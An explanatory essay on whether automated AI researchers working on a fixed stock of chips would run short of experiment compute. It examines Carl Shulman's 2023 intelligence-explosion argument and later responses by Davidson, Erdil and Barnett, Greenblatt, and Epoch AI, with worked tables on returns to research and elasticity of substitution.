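# Would automated AI researchers run short of computing power? Carl Shulman's argument and the compute objection

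## Shulman's argument and where computing power enters it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that AI progress keeps speeding up. In one version, the stock of computer chips stays the same and all the acceleration comes from better software. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calls this a software intelligence explosion. It could be especially fast because it would not depend on factories producing more chips. The main doubt is whether there would be enough computing power, or "compute". AI researchers learn what works by running experiments on chips, and automating the researchers does not give a company more chips.

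In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 14 June 2023, Carl Shulman argued that such a feedback loop is a realistic prospect. Shulman was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the EA Forum's entry on him, he had earlier been a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There, about ten years before the interview, he did a first version of the same analysis using the records of Intel and other chipmakers. He and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, talked for eight hours. The first part lasts two hours and 44 minutes and also covers primate brains, robot factories and the risk of an AI takeover.

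### Training, experiments and effective compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the computing power used in the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas in other runs, many of them much smaller, and those experiments use research compute. Running a finished model is called inference, and it uses inference compute. An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do a human AI researcher's work and that a company can run in many copies. Running those copies would take inference compute.

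Experiments take a large share of what AI companies spend on computing power for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing power in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, generating artificial training data and other development work. Final runs took 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably lower than their share of the spending.

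Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance a given amount of computing yields. If a new training method matches an older method's benchmark score with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is called software progress. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that doubles both its chips and its efficiency has four times the effective compute.

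In 2023 Shulman, citing Epoch AI, gave doubling times of about two years for hardware performance per dollar, about six months for spending on large training runs, and less than a year for algorithmic efficiency. Elsewhere in the conversation he put the figure for algorithmic efficiency at eight months. Together, these rates give about four doublings of effective compute a year, one and a half of them from algorithmic efficiency.

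### The loop in hardware

Shulman started with hardware because the historical data are good. He drew on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which covers a period when the computing power a dollar could buy rose a million-fold while the labour needed to keep improving it rose 18-fold. Some readers take the 18-fold rise as a sign that progress is stalling.

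Shulman compared the million-fold gain in computing per dollar with the 18-fold increase in labour. The gain is about 20 doublings and the increase is a little over four, so each doubling of labour went with nearly five doublings of computing per dollar. This means each doubling of computing per dollar required about 16% more labour than the one before. Patel quoted annual growth rates from the same paper, 35% for transistor density and 7% for researchers, which give a similar ratio of about 4.4.

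Historically, the industry had to hire and train people to get the extra labour, and better chips did not supply it. Shulman asked what happens when AI systems do the work. If one AI worker can replace one engineer, twice the computing power runs twice as many workers. The next doubling of computing power needs 16% more labour, and the industry has 100% more, so it takes about 58% as long as the last one. The doubling after that comes sooner still. Diminishing returns still use up part of each gain in labour, but the rest speeds up progress.

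### Why software comes first

Shulman nevertheless expected the explosion to begin in software, because a company can run a better algorithm immediately on every GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computing) it already has. Chip designs would also improve quickly if AI did the work of a million designers instead of the ten thousand or so at Nvidia. But a new design improves only the chips that Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, makes afterwards, and the first of them take some months to arrive.

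Even with a fixed number of chips, automated researchers can increase their own research capacity by making algorithms more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, or a smaller number of more capable ones. Shulman thought the second option was often the better use of the gain. He told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that, for this reason, picturing the effect of AI researchers by their number gives a lower bound.

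Shulman thought the loop could start before AI matches people at everything, once it adds about as much to research as the human staff do, raising their productivity by 50% or 100%. A much smaller contribution, like that of a fax machine that makes office workers 0.1% more productive, would not set off an explosion. With a 100% increase, efficiency, which had been doubling every eight months, would double every four.

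Later in the interview he said that each doubling of software efficiency takes perhaps 25 to 35% more effort than the one before. He did not work the figures through as a series. Suppose that automated researchers do all the research, the first doubling takes eight months, each further doubling needs 30% more effort than the last, and each doubling also doubles the research workforce.

| Doubling | Effort needed | Workforce | Months taken | Months elapsed |
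|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 1.3 | 2 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Third | 1.69 | 4 | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 8 | 2.2 | 18.8 |

Each interval is 0.65 times the one before (1.3 divided by 2), so the infinite series adds up to 8 ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 23 months. If the 30% figure were 25% or 35%, the total would be about 21 or 25 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take less than 23 months, compared with six years and eight months at a steady eight-month pace.

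Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the effort needed for each doubling grows relative to the workforce. If each doubling took twice the effort of the last, the larger workforce would only just keep up, and doublings would still come every eight months. The standard measure is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A 30% rise in effort per doubling corresponds to an r of about 2.6. If labour is the only input, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

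The series implies endless doublings within two years, which is impossible. Shulman expected software gains to run out as algorithms approached the best that the available hardware allows, though only after AI had become, in his words, "wildly super intelligent". The series also leaves out experiments, and this simplification matters more for the compute objection. In the table, researchers produce better algorithms, and chips are used only to run the researchers.

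### The compute objection

Tom Davidson, who had earlier built a detailed model of AI takeoff from work that Shulman began, states the objection plainly in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers it the best objection there is, but not a decisive one.

The compute objection starts from the premise that AI research is empirical. Researchers can't work out from first principles whether a change to a model's design or training data will help, so they have to train a model with the change and measure the result. Shulman accepted this premise, telling Patel that machine learning "has been quite an experimental field" and that its practitioners learn an enormous amount by experiment.

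Experiments need chips, and automated researchers add labour without adding chips. They also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A company with a million automated researchers and the same data centre as last year could devise, code and check its experiments far faster than before, and could choose them better. The sceptic in Davidson's account accepts these gains. Past a certain point, though, the experiments are as well chosen as they can be, and adding researchers only makes the wait for chips longer.

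That by itself would leave progress fast but steady. The last premise, that ideas get harder to find, makes it slow down. As researchers use up the easy improvements, each new one takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, they can't run more experiments in a given time, so the interval between improvements grows.

Suppose instead, with the same numbers, that the number of experiments must rise by 30% for each doubling of efficiency, and that the chips can run only a fixed number a month. Successive doublings then take 8, 10.4, 13.5 and 17.6 months, however many researchers there are. This is the most extreme form of the objection, in which labour cannot make up for any of the missing compute. The table above shows the opposite extreme, in which experiments do not matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe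 the dispute in terms of two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. They argue that if the two are complements, so that each is of limited use without the other, self-improvement fizzles out for lack of compute. Economists have a formula for the cases between the two extremes.

### What Shulman conceded

Patel never put the objection to Shulman in this form, so readers have to piece together Shulman's answers (better algorithms, smaller experiments, more chips) and his concessions from different parts of the conversation.

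Shulman made his broadest concession within the first few minutes, at the end of the hardware case. He said the loop works to the extent that its output can serve as the input it needs, and that if research also needs other inputs, "eventually those become a bottleneck". He didn't name a particular input, but research compute fits the description closely, since a software loop by definition makes no chips.

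Shulman also warned against crediting all measured software progress to cleverness. Analysts measure this progress by how much less computing is now needed to achieve an old result, which includes some gains that depend on having more compute. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Some efficiency gains also come only with bigger models, which get more out of each GPU but take a great many GPUs to train.

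This weakens the worked example more than Shulman acknowledged. He based his estimate of the returns to software research on work by Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The workforce took several years to double, while efficiency doubled in less than one, so labour appears to be very productive. But by Shulman's own figures, spending on large training runs was doubling every six months at around the same time. If budgets for experiments grew at anything like that rate, some of the efficiency gains came from the added computing power. Researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would then need more than 30% extra effort for each doubling of efficiency, though the interview doesn't give enough information to tell how much more.

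Shulman also said that computer time was not the main cost of designing or making chips. Even in AI software, which had become compute-intensive, he said a lab like DeepMind had still spent more on salaries than on experiments. He added that spending had recently shifted heavily towards compute.

Spending on compute has kept rising since. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The two 2026 figures cover more than research, and none of these figures comes with a payroll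 figure for comparison. Still, the view that AI research budgets go mainly to salaries was already becoming outdated when Shulman gave the interview, and a chip shortage could hold research back more when most of the budget goes to chips.

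## Shulman's replies: better algorithms, smaller experiments, more chips

When Patel asked how AI would feed back into AI progress, Shulman said that a better algorithm works at once on every chip a company owns. He was not discussing a shortage of experiments, but his point partly answers the compute objection, because an algorithm that lets training use less computing power does the same for test runs.

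Davidson argues in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, provided the models in those experiments stay at the same level of capability. During a software intelligence explosion, a lab would therefore gain both researchers and experiments, whereas the compute objection assumes that the number of experiments stays fixed.

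### Near-frontier experiments

Davidson also supplies the sceptic's comeback. Researchers want to know what will work in the next large model, and a test on a model of last year's standard may not tell them. On this view the scarce input is the near-frontier experiment, one whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training run. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of these experiments that a company can run as

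E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The fraction is the number of full-size training runs that the research chips could carry out. The factor x, which is at least 1, is the gain from extrapolating from smaller tests. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size run, x is 1,000. Each row of the table below changes one thing about a lab that has equal research and training compute and tests only at full size.

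| Change | Effective research compute | Effective training compute | x | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithms become twice as efficient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Research chips double | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tests at 1/1,000 scale suffice | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A better algorithm that doubles what the research chips can do also doubles the effective size of the model the experiments are meant to inform, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

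Whitfill and Wu point out that even a large x has no effect on whether an explosion happens if it stays fixed, as it would if automated researchers extrapolated no better than people do. A lab that has always tested at a thousandth of full size runs many more experiments than one that tests at full size, but its number of experiments still doesn't grow.

Davidson's doubling counts only if x doubles every time efficiency does. Suppose a lab starts with test runs at a thousandth of the frontier and keeps the test models at the same capability. After ten doublings of efficiency, it can run about a thousand times as many of them, but each is a millionth of the effective size of the final run. So the reply about better algorithms works only if experiments remain informative as they shrink relative to the final run.

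### What Shulman said about small experiments

Nearly an hour and a half into the interview, Shulman said that computer science suits AI because a computer can check a program immediately. Patel asked whether AI research would give such quick feedback, since testing an idea might require a $10 million training run. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be "quite expensive". He suggested that AI could build up its research ability by generalising from small maths and programming problems and from work with small networks. Patel said "fair enough" and changed the subject.

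This is the only exchange in the interview that addresses the objection directly, and it is ambiguous. Much of Shulman's answer seems to be about how an AI could learn to do research when practice on large models costs too much. Maths problems may help to train a good researcher, but they can't show whether a new design will work in a large model. His remark about small networks is more relevant, though he gave no evidence that findings from small networks apply to large ones.

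In 2024 Shulman answered a series of objections to explosive growth in another podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Six of them appear in the chapter titles, including slow economic growth today and declining returns to intelligence, but a shortage of computing power for experiments does not. He came closest to it when explaining why computers have done so little for growth. He said that doubling the amount of computing had historically brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, because other inputs didn't keep up. He expected this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI took over more tasks. The compute objection uses the same reasoning, but with computing power as the input that doesn't keep up as researchers multiply.

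### Do small results carry over?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that training a language model became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Earlier work had usually treated the efficiency gain from a new method as a single number, but they let it vary with the amount of compute.

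They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The combined gain, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, was a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better training data, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

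Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, all below 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold. The other large gain that depended on scale was 3.7-fold and came from "Chinchilla scaling", a better way of dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the team could reconstruct.

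Shulman's examples of software innovation were the Transformer, Chinchilla scaling and flash attention. The first two are the changes whose value depended most on scale. Flash attention saves time and energy without reducing the number of calculations, so Gundlach and colleagues' measure leaves it out.

The results support Shulman on ordinary improvements. Transformers with and without the post-2017 components improved with scale at almost the same rate, so a lab could test those components on small models and trust what it finds. But these components account for little of the total gain. The changes that mattered most look modest in a small test, so a lab might pass over them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that a lab might even reject an algorithm that does worse in small models but better in large ones.

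Small experiments have already misled the field once. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for how to grow models and datasets together, but it recommended too little data. Chinchilla scaling corrected the rule, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive it.

On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage in models that are tiny by current standards. A lab can train a new design at several sizes and see whether its lead widens. That is a real reason to expect a high x, though the team chose what to compare with hindsight, and their figure for 2023 is sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs. Errors in a measured slope matter more the further a lab extrapolates, and in a software explosion on fixed chips it would have to extrapolate further with every doubling.

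### Scarcer experiments and steady progress

In his second answer to the sceptic, Davidson says that the largest training runs grew much faster over ten years than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

Recent growth rates support his view for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest language-model training runs grow four to five times a year. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026). At those rates, the number of full-size runs the world's chips could carry out falls by roughly a sixth to a third every year.

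Leading labs, where most near-frontier experiments would take place, are different. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, nearly as fast as the compute used in training runs. In 2025 it could probably run more near-frontier experiments than before, since Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and the company's research and development spending was on course to rise by 80% that year. So Davidson's history may show only that progress continued while the leading labs could run about as many near-frontier experiments as before.

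A critic can also question what "did not slow" means. Gundlach and colleagues show that when gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. They consider a series of Transformers of one modern type, each trained with more compute than the last. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice the baseline when measured against a standard Transformer. The gain over LSTMs keeps growing even if nobody invents anything new. Since the compute budgets of notable models were growing about fourfold a year, some of the steady progress in Davidson's decade may have come from larger training runs, which a lab with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging.

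*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise AI capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Past that point, automated researchers could greatly improve algorithms and see little benefit until more chips arrived. Forecasters usually assume instead that capability tracks effective compute, so that better algorithms always help.

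The actual record is less extreme, and algorithms whose benefits depend on scale can still bring large gains on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a lab still training LSTMs with 2023 levels of compute would have gained a factor of about 350 by switching to early Transformers, without buying any chips. Today's labs have far more compute than that, so a new design that does best at large scale would help immediately, but its advantage would then stop growing if the chips stayed fixed. How far software could go therefore depends on how many such designs remain to be found and whether researchers can recognise them without a large training run, and Davidson's history does not settle either question.

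### More chips

Shulman's remarks about adding chips come from three other parts of the conversation. In the first, Patel asked whether the money and compute for ever larger training runs would run out before AI could help much with research. Shulman replied that companies could increase the supply of compute more than tenfold by redirecting existing factories to AI chips and using the AI chips in their own clouds for large training runs. In 2021, he said, Nvidia accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue, and most of that was not for AI. A trillion-dollar training run would need new factories, which can take a long time to build, though he thought very high AI revenues could speed up construction.

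Much later, while discussing how an AI takeover might happen, he said a large fraction of the world's compute would probably go to training runs and the automated research community. He expected companies to pool their resources because doubling the compute in one such community would be more useful than starting a separate one.

These replies are about reallocating resources, and Shulman himself called the rapid redirection of resources into AI "a one-time thing". A lab that already uses 30% of its chips for experiments can run at most 3.3 times as many experiments by using all of its chips. In the extreme case where labour cannot replace compute, doublings take 8 months, then 10.4, then 13.5 and so on. The extra chips would cut the first doubling to 2.4 months, but the sixth would still take nearly nine months.

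OpenAI had less slack than that. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent $1.8 billion on inference compute, besides the $5 billion for research and development. Research and development therefore already had nearly three-quarters of the total, and taking the rest would have increased its compute by a factor of only about 1.4. For 2025, the projected spending on research and development was $9 billion, and press reports put spending on all cloud compute at $16 billion. If both figures are right, the share for research and development fell to a little over half, and the possible increase rose to a factor of about 1.8.

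How much of this money counts as spending on experiments depends on the accounting. In press reports of OpenAI's own figures, spending on "training" is three times spending on "research", and Whitfill and Wu assume that ratio for every lab and every year in their data. But if everything except final runs counts as research, Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final runs. (Cheryl Wu co-wrote both papers.) A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their calculation for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot over time.

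A lab also couldn't give all its chips to experiments, because the automated researchers need chips to run on. Agents already compete with experiments for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. Paying customers want the same chips, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. However, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, as Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), so automated researchers may need a shrinking share of the chips for a given amount of work.

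A lab can also take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied labs together probably used less than half. In principle, OpenAI could have increased its compute seven- to tenfold without any new chips being made. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But this source of growth is limited. If the top two labs start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years.

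After that, labs can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Shulman came closest to this subject when Patel asked whether the explosion could happen with software alone if hardware progress stopped. He took the question to mean that chip technology would stop improving, and answered mostly about making more chips of the same design. He thought longer production runs and larger factories might cut the cost of computing by another factor of ten before energy became the limit. His answer does not cover the case the compute objection is about, in which the number of chips is fixed as well.

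In practice the number is rising quickly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. This measures new chips, whereas Emberson's 3.3 is the growth of the total stock. If sales keep growing at this rate, growth in the stock will settle towards the same rate, and a tenfold increase will take about two and a half years. That is longer than the 23 months that all the software doublings take in the series built on Shulman's figures.

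## Whether extra researchers can replace computing power

If new chips arrive too slowly, automated researchers are limited to the experiments they can already run, and their progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed this question in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They mainly argue that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs, not research, but they treat AI research as a special case because it might create a feedback loop.

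Earlier work at Epoch AI found that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input. Erdil and Barnett think that condition is probably false, because research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three to four times a year. This suggests that compute matters. But AI also gained a lot of money and researchers during those years, and Erdil and Barnett accept that they can't tell from this correlation how much researchers could achieve without the extra compute.

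If labour and compute are complements, eventually only more chips can keep software progress accelerating. AI could help produce chips faster, but only if companies used it throughout the chip supply chain and probably in the industries that serve it.

How soon that point comes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of "no good estimate" for AI research. They borrow a value of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They write that at this value a software explosion would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. They add that decades of partial automation, from programming libraries to laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, had not caused an explosion in research by early 2025. Epoch AI's article describes all this evidence as low in quality and accepts that σ in AI research could be 1 or more,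 but still treats a software explosion as unlikely by default.

### The formula and its ceilings

Economists define σ by how buyers respond to prices. If chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers and σ is 0.7, a lab that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by about 7%. When σ is the same for every mix of inputs, the formula for output is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

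Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, L is cognitive labour, and α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.4. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is negative, a large input becomes a small number in the average, so the result depends mostly on the scarce input.

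In Forethought's April 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson sets α to 0.5 and today's compute, labour and pace of progress to 1 each. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). The table shows that pace as a multiple of today's.

| Labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
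| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

With the manufacturing elasticity, no number of automated researchers could push progress beyond about six times today's pace. Davidson had heard that estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

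Davidson's best guess for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the choice within this range makes little difference while total labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. The table supports this at 10 times, where the pace is 2.8 or 3.2. But at 1,000 times the pace is 10 or 32, a substantial, threefold difference in research speed.

The difference matters even more for whether progress keeps accelerating. At the start, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.5%. If ρ is 0, that effect stays the same as labour grows. If ρ is −0.2, the same 1% adds only 0.2% once labour has grown a thousandfold, and the returns to software research, r, shrink in the same proportion. An r that began at 2 would by then be 0.8, so progress would be slowing down, though still ten times faster than today.

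The same arithmetic may explain Erdil and Barnett's claim that the explosion would end before a tenfold gain, which Davidson could not trace. If σ is 0.7, a tenfold increase in labour cuts r to about 54% of its starting value, so acceleration stops before then unless r started above about 1.8. Shulman's figures imply that r starts at about 2.6, in which case progress would keep accelerating until efficiency had risen nearly 30-fold.

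### Davidson's case for a weaker limit

Davidson rejects the manufacturing figure partly on evidence about how economists obtained such figures. Their studies are prone to measurement problems and typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software explosion would change it by factors of thousands. As far as Davidson knows, nobody has tested the formula over that range, and economists use it more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to data. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of six, but the true ceiling could be lower as well as higher.

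Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ, and a ρ of 0 describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms can't make full use of extra workers at first, but in time invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking automated researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They might, but they would also need to test new ways of doing research, and the tests would use scarce chips.

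The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. These are informed guesses about a situation none of the eight has seen. Better researchers would raise the ceiling only if they got more out of each experiment. If their talent only has the same effect as extra labour, they would reach the same ceiling sooner.

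Davidson's range for ρ depends most on which maximum speed-ups he finds believable. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3 and casts doubt on those below −0.2. He formed this view by talking to AI researchers and thinking through what a lab could do with abundant labour. It is a judgement about the point in dispute, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

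His last argument is that the formula may have the wrong shape. It describes a process in which a shortage of either input holds everything back, whereas there may be many routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the limit. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, Davidson had listed eight ways around the need for costly experiments. Five would get more from each experiment:

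- catching bugs before a run starts
- stopping runs early
- studying the results for longer
- planning experiments across the whole lab
- designing them better

The other three are to run smaller experiments, use methods that need no large ones, and find new kinds of improvement that nobody has explored because skilled labour is expensive.

The first five mostly remove waste, so they stop helping once little waste is left. There is better evidence for methods that need no large experiments. Davidson and his co-authors found that a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model could often help more, in a particular domain, than five times as much training compute. Whether labs could find enough of these improvements for years' worth of progress is again a matter of judgement.

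At the end of the April note, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without additional hardware. His estimate already accounts for compute bottlenecks. He wasn't sure he disagreed with Erdil and Barnett's conclusion, and his whole range is compatible with their word "unlikely".

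### Are researchers and chips in balance today?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to how both sides used the formula. They set compute and labour at 1 and weighted them equally, which treats today's mix as balanced. He thought such a balance would be an astonishing coincidence. He imagined a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal employee. A calculation starting from Bob's pace would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could speed him up only a few times, but real labs already work far faster than that.

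Greenblatt also estimated that over 13 years the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and human labour by three or four. If the two are in balance now, ρ is −0.4, and compute has grown 100,000 times more than labour, then compute was so scarce at the start of the period that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1%. Greenblatt doubted that the effect would have been so small. He added that if compute and labour were strong complements, labs would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but that share has risen.

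Davidson found this fairly compelling against the simple formula, and it strengthened his view that ρ is above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if K stands for near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has changed far less than raw compute, and a lab has to keep spending more on chips just to stop that number from falling.

He also defended his starting point. Labs pay very high salaries to top researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be the only thing holding research back. At Bob's company, by contrast, nobody would pay for more chips.

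This shows that both inputs are valuable today, but not that they are equally valuable. The ceiling depends heavily on their weights. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 times today's pace if α is 0.3, but only 2.4 times if α is 0.7. A lab that spends efficiently would divide its research budget in proportion to these weights, so a budget spent mostly on chips suggests that α is above 0.5 and the ceiling is lower than Davidson's.

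Greenblatt also imagined a lab with OpenAI's resources but whose staff think ten times more slowly, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this lab would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, he argued, then staff who were ten times faster and all as good as OpenAI's best should bring a similar gain, because it would be surprising if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the present human level. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against the version of the formula that counts near-frontier experiments, but not a decisive one, since a defender of the formula could reply that extra compute would be useless to the slower lab.

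### Experiment compute in Davidson's models

Davidson had included experiment compute in his models well before this exchange. His 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, which grew out of Shulman's work, simulates spending, chips and software together. In its model, machines and equipment limit how much AI labour can add to the economy or to hardware research, and compute for experiments limits how much it can add to software research.

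He estimated, in what he called a "wild guess", that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would raise economic output about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. So he already believed that research depends much less on equipment than ordinary production does. He thought a software-only explosion more likely than not, but said that the need for experiments that use a lot of computing power could prevent it. Chips also become better and more plentiful during his simulation, which eases any shortage.

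Davidson and Tom Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) holds experiment compute constant from the day a company fully automates its AI research. In the model, 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher, so labour rises 900-fold at once.

The two modellers assume a σ of exactly 1, which rules out a hard ceiling from compute. With their median values, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and get in each other's way. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers directly estimated the speed-up in overall AI progress, with figures from 2 to 20. The modellers convert these to roughly 10 for software alone and, to be cautious, use a range from 2 to 32 with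 a median of 8.

What happens next depends on r. To allow for fixed compute, Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of r from about 4 to 3 for the lost growth in experiments, and then to 1.7 for the loss of the easy improvements that came with each larger scale of hardware. A further cut for improvements made before full automation brings the median to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their model also caps software at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond its level at full automation.

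| AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means a year at recent rates, with half coming from better software and half from more compute. Three years' worth from software alone is therefore six years of software progress at recent rates. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' worth in one year rises to 32%. Forethought's paper warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

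Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the explosion that Davidson defined in April amounts to five years of progress in one. The August model gives a 20 to 60% chance of that, higher than his earlier range of 10 to 40%. The assumption about σ may be part of the reason, since in April he had called a ρ of 0 "likely a bit too high".

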